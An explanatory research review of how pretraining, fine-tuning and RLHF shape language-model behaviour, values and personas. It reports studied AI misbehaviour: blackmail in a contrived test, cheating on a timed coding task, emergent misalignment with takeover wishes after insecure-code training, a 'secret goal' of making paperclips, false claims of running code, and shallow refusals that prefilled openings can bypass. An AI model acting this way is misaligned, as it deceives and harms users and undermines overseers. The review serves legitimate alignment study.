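*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this narrowing in Llama 2 and Llama 3. It calculated the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among. A model with a value of 6 is as unpredictable as a fair die. Tuning cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Giving a base model a few opening words in an assistant's style narrowed its choices similarly, which suggests that the base model could already produce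 the predictable continuations that tuning selects.

### A thousand examples, and then three

Lin and colleagues were testing the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

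Zhou and colleagues therefore tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they called LIMA, on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of these examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform tone. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4.

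This fits Christiano's opinion that good imitation achieves most of what RLHF does. But LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. In OpenAI's InstructGPT tests, the two models shared a base model, and labelers clearly preferred the RLHF version.

LIMA was also weak on safety. Its training data included 13 examples of how to handle a harmful request, and it responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that LIMA-style tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's harm score on dangerous requests from 3.84 to 4.63. The official chat version scored 1.00, the best of the models they tested. A thousand mostly helpful examples seem to have taught the model to help with dangerous requests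 too.

Lin and colleagues went further with URIAL, a method that changes no weights. It puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question. The text consists of a system prompt describing a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three sample exchanges. In these, the user asks for types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers open warmly, use numbered lists where they suit the question, and close with a summary or a friendly remark. In the third, the assistant refuses and suggests talking to somebody.

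GPT models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as clarity and safety. With URIAL, the base Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. The base Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its RLHF version averaged 4.67. The smaller base Llama 2 averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47, but only 2.90 without URIAL's examples.

URIAL isn't independent of RLHF, however. Lin and colleagues adapted the system prompt from Llama 2 Chat and modelled the sample answers on the habits of ChatGPT and similar assistants, including the numbered lists, which they suspected came from reward models. So the experiment shows that a base model can imitate an RLHF-trained assistant after seeing three sample answers in that style, but someone first had to find out that people like such answers.

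The result also aged badly. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions with follow-ups, graded out of 10:

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
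| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's score on first answers hardly changed from one base model to the next, while the tuned versions of the stronger models scored at least a point higher. URIAL did poorly on follow-up questions partly because its examples contain none. Adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success had little to do with its examples. Lin and colleagues also made the models always pick the most likely token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, a newer version of the base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The 6.61 is better evidence for the imitation view than the URIAL score, since nobody had shown the model what an assistant sounds like.

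### How a few tokens decide a refusal

The biggest weakness in the token count is that, at every position, the base model was continuing an answer the chat model had begun. Once an answer starts with "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model will probably go on to answer the question, but it might never have started that way on its own.

Refusals show most clearly how two models can agree on nearly every token and still behave differently. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. Its 325-token reply began "I cannot fulfill your request". Suppose that Lin's method marks the first three of those tokens as shifted. The rest of a polite refusal is easy to predict after "I cannot fulfill", and if the base model agrees with all of it, the two models match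 on 99% of the tokens. The base model might still have given the instructions if it had written the reply from the start.

Qi and colleagues tested how much those first words matter, using 330 harmful requests. On its own, the base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the chat version to none. The researchers then supplied the opening words and let the base model finish:

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers |
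|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% |

The base model could already complete a refusal once it had begun one, since people who begin a sentence with "I cannot" rarely go on to comply. But it did not tend to begin that way. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

The model already refuses occasionally, so making refusals universal takes only a few nats of KL divergence. The imitation view correctly describes almost every word of the refusal, but the decision to refuse came from training after pretraining.

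Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and compared how Llama 2 Chat and its base model predicted each token. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts its continuation much as the base model would.

Neither training stage does much to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse, so the SFT data contains no examples of stopping halfway. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model itself writes. A model that opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little to penalize.

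### Newer models and reasoning

Lin's results are from 2023, and later work has found changes beyond style. Chen and colleagues retrained only the base Llama 2's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into next-token probabilities, to match the chat version's predictions. This reproduced all of the chat version's improvement in safety and toxicity. On average, it reproduced 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and only 58% of the improvement in school mathematics.

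One example is a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330. The model with the retrained last layer set out the sum as neatly as the chat model, but wrote $894 instead of the chat model's correct total, $694. The 6 is a single token, and the base model gives 8 a higher probability at that position, so the 6 counts as one shifted token, the same as a "Hello".

The superficial alignment hypothesis was vague about how little training counts as superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of a model, including any data or weights the program needs. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results, but getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training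 shortened the program by several orders of magnitude, making it easy to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are less like their base models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Lin's method to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and compared it with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models without reasoning training. The share of mismatched tokens fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose and stayed near 30%. Mismatches clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The paper concluded that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following.

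The difference in size could explain some of that, but probably not most of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same kind of reasoning training matched the large one throughout. A more serious limitation is that the large model learned its reasoning by imitating another model's text, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of training on a reward.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, avoids both problems. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of token positions in one version, SimpleRL, and at more than 83% in the other, DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed predictions at far more positions.

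The team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They had the base model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models' predictions clearly diverged. On average this replaced 38 tokens per answer, or just under 4%. Accuracy rose from 8% to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers lowered accuracy to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

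This experiment is a much stronger test than ranking tokens in a finished answer, because the base model wrote everything between the substitutions. Even where predictions diverged, the SimpleRL model's first choice was in the base model's top three over 90% of the time. Lin's method would have counted nearly all of those tokens as unshifted or marginal, though together they tripled the score.

The experiment rewarded correct answers, so it can't show how sparse the effects of rater approval are. It is still relevant to the role of the KL penalty, because the DAPO version was trained without one and its predictions matched the base model's at most positions, even though its accuracy rose from 8% to about 45%.

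## Which training stage sets the values of Llama, Qwen and Gemini

Counting changed tokens can't show where an assistant's opinions come from, because changing a few words can reverse a position on abortion. A more direct test is to save copies of a model at many points during training and ask each copy the same contentious questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) ran this test on the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

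The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion, religion and the death penalty. They included questions of opinion, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and excluded factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is.

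Each saved model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The paper averages these estimates over each topic and calls the resulting three numbers, which add up to 1, the model's value on that topic. If the neutral share rises from 0.30 to 0.68 during a stage of training, the drift is 0.38.

This measure is coarse. Opposition to immigration gets the same label whether the reasons are economic or cultural, and "neutral" covers both a balanced essay and a refusal to discuss the topic. The labels seem reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o assigned the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers.

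### Two sets of demonstrations, two sets of opinions

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model twice. One version learned from WildChat, about 256,000 examples taken from people's real conversations with GPT-3.5. The other learned from Alpaca, about 47,000 synthetic tasks with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The creators of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions. The table gives the change in the neutral share:

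| Model | WildChat, immigration | WildChat, abortion | Alpaca, immigration | Alpaca, abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +0.38 | +0.73 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Llama 8B | +0.36 | +0.76 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Qwen 4B | +0.36 | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 8B | +0.31 | +0.40 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The WildChat models' share of neutral answers was within the margin of error of its peak by the first saved checkpoint, 500 steps into a run of about 6,000. Training on Alpaca instead tended to make models' answers more supportive. On immigration, the supportive share of Llama 3B's answers rose by 0.15.

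When asked about closing the gates to immigrants, the base Qwen 4B gave an answer in favor of keeping them open because immigrants enrich communities and the economy. After fine-tuning on WildChat, its answer began with a disclaimer that as an AI it had no personal opinions, followed by both sides of the issue. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its answer gave much the same opinion as the base model's in fewer words.

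Both results closely match the data. Of the WildChat conversations on these topics, 72% were neutral. Bhatia and colleagues checked 500 of the neutral ones and found that 62% were refusals. A model trained to predict such conversations will also learn to refuse.

This is good evidence that imitation sets an assistant's stances, but the models were imitating other assistants that OpenAI had already trained on human approval. GPT-3.5's habit of disclaiming opinions may well have started because its raters rewarded it. If so, Llama learned the habit by predicting text that contained it, and comparing only Llama's own training stages makes the habit look like the result of imitation alone.

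### What standard preference data changed

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, or SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but has no reference policy, so nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point. It trains the model until the preferred answer's average log probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by a set margin.

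The preferences came from two widely used public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs of answers each. For Llama 3B, the neutral share changed as follows, first in fine-tuning on WildChat and then in training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
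| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The paper describes this stage as causing "minimal to no value drift". That is fair for abortion, where fine-tuning moved the model several times as far as any preference method did. It is less accurate for climate change, where PPO raised the supportive share by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, which undid nearly all of the neutrality that fine-tuning had added. Bhatia and colleagues call these shifts low, but a person who asked the model about climate policy before and after this stage would probably notice the difference.

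They attribute the small shifts to preference pairs in which both answers typically take the same side. Such pairs often differ only in style or tone, so they contain little information about which stance people prefer. The formula for the optimal policy also suggests that the shifts should be small. If a reward model gives the same score to a polite answer for immigration and an equally polite one against it, their relative probability stays where fine-tuning left it, even with a very weak KL penalty.

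### Pairs built to disagree

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues collected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model answer each one twice, once as a firm supporter of the value in question and once as a firm opponent. They made two versions of the dataset, one that always marked the supportive answer as preferred and one that always marked the opposing answer as preferred.

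The table shows how far training moved the favored stance in Llama 3B, starting from the version fine-tuned on WildChat:

| Topic | Stance favored by the pairs | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
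| Climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

(In the running text, the paper attributes the 0.46 to the supportive stance, but its full results make clear that opposition rose by that amount.)

PPO barely changed the model's stances, while DPO changed them a lot. According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies stances that the fine-tuned model already favored and shifts the model only partway toward stances it didn't. Qwen 4B fits this description well. DPO raised its support for immigration by 0.56 but its opposition by only 0.16. On the death penalty, where the preferences were reversed, opposition rose by 0.50 and support by 0.16.

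Llama's results on abortion don't fit the pattern of amplification, because DPO made a rare stance dominant. The stance's share rose by 0.90, and since a share can't exceed 1, it must have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more. SimPO is a better example of amplification in this model, since it strengthened support on all three topics and hardly increased opposition on any.

The paper also gives a doubtful explanation for the pattern, that DPO's training signal is strongest when the fine-tuned model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. DPO's loss depends on how far each probability has moved from the reference policy. None has moved at the start of training, so every pair begins with the same weight, however unlikely its preferred answer is. Something else must make unfamiliar stances harder to learn. Perhaps the network needs larger changes to argue fluently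 for a side it seldom takes.

### Weak contrast, the KL penalty and short runs

A model's values may stay stable because the preference data contains too little disagreement about values, or because the KL penalty keeps the model close to the stances it learned in fine-tuning. These two explanations are easy to confuse.

The DPO runs are clear evidence that the choice of preference data affects how much a model's values change. With the same starting model and the same $\beta$, DPO changed support for immigration by 0.02 on UltraFeedback and by 0.53 on the constructed pairs, even though the constructed dataset was less than a sixth of the size. A developer who finds that preference training didn't change a model's politics may have used data with no useful political content.

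For the second explanation, Bhatia and colleagues point to the KL penalty in PPO's objective. They varied the KL coefficient for Llama 3B on abortion, immigration and climate change. The penalty does restrain values to some extent. A large coefficient kept the model's stances close to where they started, and a smaller one let them drift further, as the formula predicts.

The KL penalty is unlikely to be the main reason that PPO changed the model so little. Suppose the fine-tuned model opposes abortion in 10% of its answers. Opposing it every time would take a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, and at a coefficient of 0.05 the penalty for that is about 0.12 points of reward. A gap of 0.12 points between two answers means that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one about 53% of the time. In the constructed pairs, the favored stance won every time, so a reward model that had learned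 the pattern should have produced a much larger gap. The best policy for PPO's objective would then have taken the favored stance almost every time, so training must have stopped well short of that policy.

The training settings make that plausible. PPO and SimPO used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a twentieth of DPO's, which by itself could explain much of the difference between the methods. The runs on the constructed pairs were also short, at about 890 updates, while PPO needed roughly 1,200 updates on UltraFeedback to approach its peak support for climate action. PPO also moved further on UltraFeedback (0.20) than on pairs designed to push it in that direction (0.05). Both runs used the same KL coefficient, so the KL penalty can't explain this gap.

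Results from the models fine-tuned on Alpaca point the same way. When the pairs favored opposition, PPO raised these models' opposition to abortion by 0.35, to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. When the pairs favored support, which these models already leaned toward, no topic gained more than 0.11. (The paper prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen here. One set is probably a copying error, so the result may come from a single model.)

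The contrast with WildChat probably arises because PPO learns only from answers the model itself writes. If a model answers every question about abortion with the same disclaimer, its answers earn nearly the same reward and PPO has little to reinforce. An Alpaca model takes sides, so its answers differ in reward and PPO can reinforce the higher-scoring ones. DPO doesn't depend on this variety because the dataset supplies both answers in each pair.

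SimPO's results are also evidence that the KL penalty alone doesn't explain why values shift so little. SimPO has no reference policy, yet it moved Llama's support for immigration by only 0.15, less than a third as far as DPO, which has one.

In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference policy before the loss flattens out. The paper says the opposite, probably by mistake, when it attributes the lower drift at a smaller $\beta$ to the model staying closer to that policy. In the DPO loss printed earlier in the paper, $\beta$ multiplies the change in log-odds between the preferred and the rejected answer. To reach an implicit reward gap of 3 points, the log-odds must change by 6 nats if $\beta$ is 0.5, but by 30 nats if $\beta$ is 0.1. Short training runs don't always follow the formula, so a smaller $\beta$ could still lead to less drift, but closeness to the reference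 policy couldn't be the reason.

### Gemini with and without its later training

The models in *Value Drifts* have at most 8 billion parameters, and their training is much simpler than a commercial assistant's. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published a similar comparison on commercial models in a short post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. The team fine-tuned pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual mixture of demonstrations, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the remaining stages, including reinforcement learning.

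The comparison used four kinds of evaluation:

- **Alignment dilemmas.** Each model faced a single prompt that described a difficult choice. A grading model judged how often it chose wrongly, and how often it seemed aware that it was in a test.
- **Safety.** The team measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, and how often it refused a harmless request that only looked harmful.
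- **Cheating at programming.** Each model had to speed up a piece of code, with a script it couldn't edit timing the result. A grading model looked for solutions that cheated.
- **Ordinary use.** The models answered 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's free AI Studio service, and grading models searched the reasoning and answers for particular behaviors.

The team found the two versions "remarkably similar" on all of them, though it had expected differences. It concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It now plans to work on fine-tuning to change how the model behaves.

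The team warned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. It also thought many of the behaviors flagged in the user prompts were false alarms. The comparison is also limited because two models can cheat equally often on average without cheating on the same problems.

The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that Gemini is an approval maximizer and that fine-tuning only prepared it for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had reshaped the model's conduct, one would expect the rates of cheating and unsafe answers to show it. But the dilemmas, the safety tests and the programming task don't measure how much people like an answer. OpenAI's comparison for InstructGPT did, and the last stage, reinforcement learning, accounted for about half of the improvement. Reinforcement learning may change how much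 people like an assistant's answers without changing how often those answers are unsafe.

The team didn't vary the KL coefficient or report the KL divergence. The similarity could therefore come from a strong KL penalty, from rewards that had little to do with these behaviors, or from demonstrations that had already taught the model what the rewards would have.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

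If fine-tuning causes a bad habit, the obvious remedy is to find the demonstrations that show it and delete them. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team reported that this works surprisingly poorly and investigated why, using three habits that the fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash had and some other models lacked:

- **Negative emotion.** The model expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.
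- **Date confusion.** When it had to summarize documents from 2026, it doubted that the year really was 2026.
- **Blackmail.** It resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario built to offer the chance.

The team replaced demonstrations instead of removing them. It took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers to them. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written the first set, which Olmo 3 had learned from. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set in turn.

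The model still blackmailed and doubted the date after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely stopped doing both after training on Olmo's original answers. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the difference came from the source of the demonstrations (the "teacher"). Scores for the Kimi and GLM versions also tended to follow their teachers' scores, although the trained models (the "students") doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

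Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and after that it hardly mattered which model had written the answers. So the three habits don't share a single source, such as a general "Gemini-ness" that a student model either picks up or doesn't.

The team then looked for the demonstrations responsible for each habit. The prompts that mattered for date confusion were the 734 where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Combining Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce the habit. The habit disappeared when the team used Olmo's answers to those prompts and Gemini's to the rest. Yet almost nothing changed when they dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's other answers.

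Replacing the answers that show a habit works better than deleting them, because the replacements show the model what to do instead. After deletion, the model does whatever fits the remaining data. Gemini's other answers may contain milder forms of the habit that a filter misses, or they may suggest a whole character that has the habit. The team couldn't tell which. Blackmail transferred particularly easily. Its rate went up when the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, and Olmo's for everything else.

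These experiments are preliminary. The team chose most of the groups of prompts by guesswork, and the model that Olmo's developers trained may have avoided blackmail only because it almost never noticed the opportunity. But the experiments show how the effects of reward can enter a model through imitation. The team says that if a teacher model acquires a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models becomes easier. So even if SFT explains nearly everything about a model, rewards may still have had a large influence on it by shaping its teacher.

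### Reward models with inherited preferences

Pretraining also influences the reward, because a reward model starts out as a copy of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the original language model's values carry over into the reward model's scores.

One study tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking. Some are based on Llama 3 and the others on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. Each reward model scored one-word answers to 54 variations on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half were about the best thing and half about the worst.

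Christian and colleagues sorted the answers using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of human concern, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion covers relationships, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship".

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect something like a preference. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of five and zero for the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. Both scored love highly, but only the Llama-based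 models scored freedom nearly as high.

Human raters' preferences can't explain the whole difference. In earlier work with the same method, Christian and colleagues examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

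Christian and colleagues next compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, a small Llama and a small Gemma, gave to the same words. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The formula that recovers a reward from two policies works for any pair of models, so it can also give the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Up to a constant, this reward is proportional to $\log q(y)-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is Gemma's probability for the word $y$ and $q(y)$ is Llama's.

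Used directly, this gives silly results, because it is largest for words that neither model would ever write. If a scrap of punctuation has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other, its score is 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 60% scores only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

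The word now scores 0.63 and the punctuation almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favor ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the formula picked out all ten.

When applied to the small Llama and Gemma models, the method gave "Freedom" the highest score of any token in their shared vocabulary. It gave the lowest score to a formatting mark and the second lowest to "Love". The same contrast appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and it generally grew with model size. This is the most convincing part of the paper because the method was not set up to look for agency or communion.

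### How much preference data it took

If people's comparisons determine what a reward model values, enough comparisons should erase the difference. Christian and colleagues tested this by training pairs of reward models, one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and the other on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical settings and data within each pair. They trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, and four other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from a separate collection.

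In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as Llama's reward model learned to score words like "families" higher and Gemma's learned to score words like "choice" higher, but it stopped narrowing after about a third of the training, and a clear difference remained. Across the other runs, the gap shrank with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 preferences to bring the two model families close together. The choice of dataset made little difference.

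That is more than many projects have used. OpenAI's summarization work trained its final reward models on about 65,000 comparisons, and each preference dataset in *Value Drifts* had about 61,000 pairs.

Even training on 100,000 preferences doesn't reliably remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and the gap between the Qwen and Llama versions remained at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

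Christian and colleagues scored single words, while reward models in practice score whole answers. Earlier tests with longer responses did show similar patterns. The controlled runs covered only small models and two dimensions of value. The researchers also didn't train an assistant against the reward models they compared, so the effect on an assistant's behavior is inferred from the scores.

### Counting the prior twice

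In the formula for the optimal policy, the prior term represents imitation and the reward term appears to represent only human judgement. If the reward model has kept some of its base model's leanings, part of the reward term also comes from pretraining.

Pretraining can influence the policy twice, through the prior and through the reward model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the policy and the reward model share a base model that gives "Love" twice the probability of "Freedom". Human raters are indifferent between the two words, but the reward model still scores "Love" 0.014 points higher because of its pretraining. That difference is equivalent to raters choosing "Love" 50.3% of the time. At InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, it adds $0.014/0.02=0.7$ nats to the log-odds, which doubles the odds of "Love" from 2:1 to 4:1.

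Lowering $\beta$ would make this worse. A developer might weaken the KL penalty to let human preferences override what the model absorbed in pretraining, but this increases the weight on the part of the reward inherited from the reward model's base model as much as the part learned from human preferences. If the reward model comes from a different family, a weaker penalty pulls the policy toward the leanings of a second base model. In either case, a large KL divergence from the reference policy is not a reliable sign that human approval caused the movement.

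## Claude as a character learned from human text

A model trained to predict pretraining text learns to write as every kind of character in it, including fictional murderers, customer-service bots and many robots that turn on their makers. The imitation view treats this model, the starting point of RLHF, as a human imitator. But staying close to it keeps an assistant human-like only if the character that answers users resembles a person, and safe only if that person is decent.

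Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) published *The Persona Selection Model* at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge cast of characters, or personas, because good prediction requires it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. In their account, post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes whenever a user sends a message. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes users as talking to a character in an AI-generated story, not to the AI itself.

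This claim is stronger than the imitation view. It implies that training changes the model's answers by changing its picture of who is giving them. If so, training on one narrow habit should also change unrelated behaviour, provided that the habit is evidence of a person's character.

### Narrow training, broad changes

Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

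Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would have written the training examples. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to insert a security hole unasked. Each independent example of this then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favor of malice.

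Suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. An honest programmer would supply it about as readily as a malicious one, so the examples don't make a malicious author more likely. Experiments tested this remedy, called inoculation prompting, and models trained on the same insecure code with an explicit request for it did not become broadly malicious. This is the most persuasive evidence for the theory, because the code was the same and only what it implied about the author differed.

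Statements about a character can also change its behaviour. One team trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Studies of models' internals also support this view. Researchers can break a model's internal activity into components called features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the broad misbehaviour that followed narrow training was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The model behaved worse when researchers strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters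 and places it near helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the models before post-training.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may overstate how many features are left over from pretraining, because those features may be easier to interpret than new ones. In one comparison, new features made up less than 1% of the total. The new features in such studies often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, including behaviours that developers care about a lot.

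### A vending machine in a blazer

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro.

The sugar answer is weak evidence, since almost every human explanation of the subject uses those phrases and a model could copy them without simulating anybody. The blazer is stronger evidence, because the model had to invent details about a person who didn't exist. Marks and colleagues also tried starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a rogue AI's goal. It is very hard to see how any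 reward could have taught the model this answer, and the answer shows that the available characters include fictional machines as well as people.

They treat expressions of panic and distress similarly, because there is no obvious reason for training to reward them. The evidence here is more mixed. Google DeepMind could reduce distress in a Gemini model by fine-tuning it on different prompts, so the demonstrations at least help determine whether the character expresses panic or distress.

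Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely would. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no, then yes, then apologized. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the model as author, not to the character it writes, just as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any inhuman behaviour can be attributed to the model's limits.

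### Whether anything acts besides the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. They describe three main possibilities:

- **The operating system.** The model runs the character as a computer runs a program and has no aims of its own.
- **The shoggoth.** The model is an alien agent, named after a fictional monster, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.
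- **The router.** Post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, and the choice itself serves some goal.

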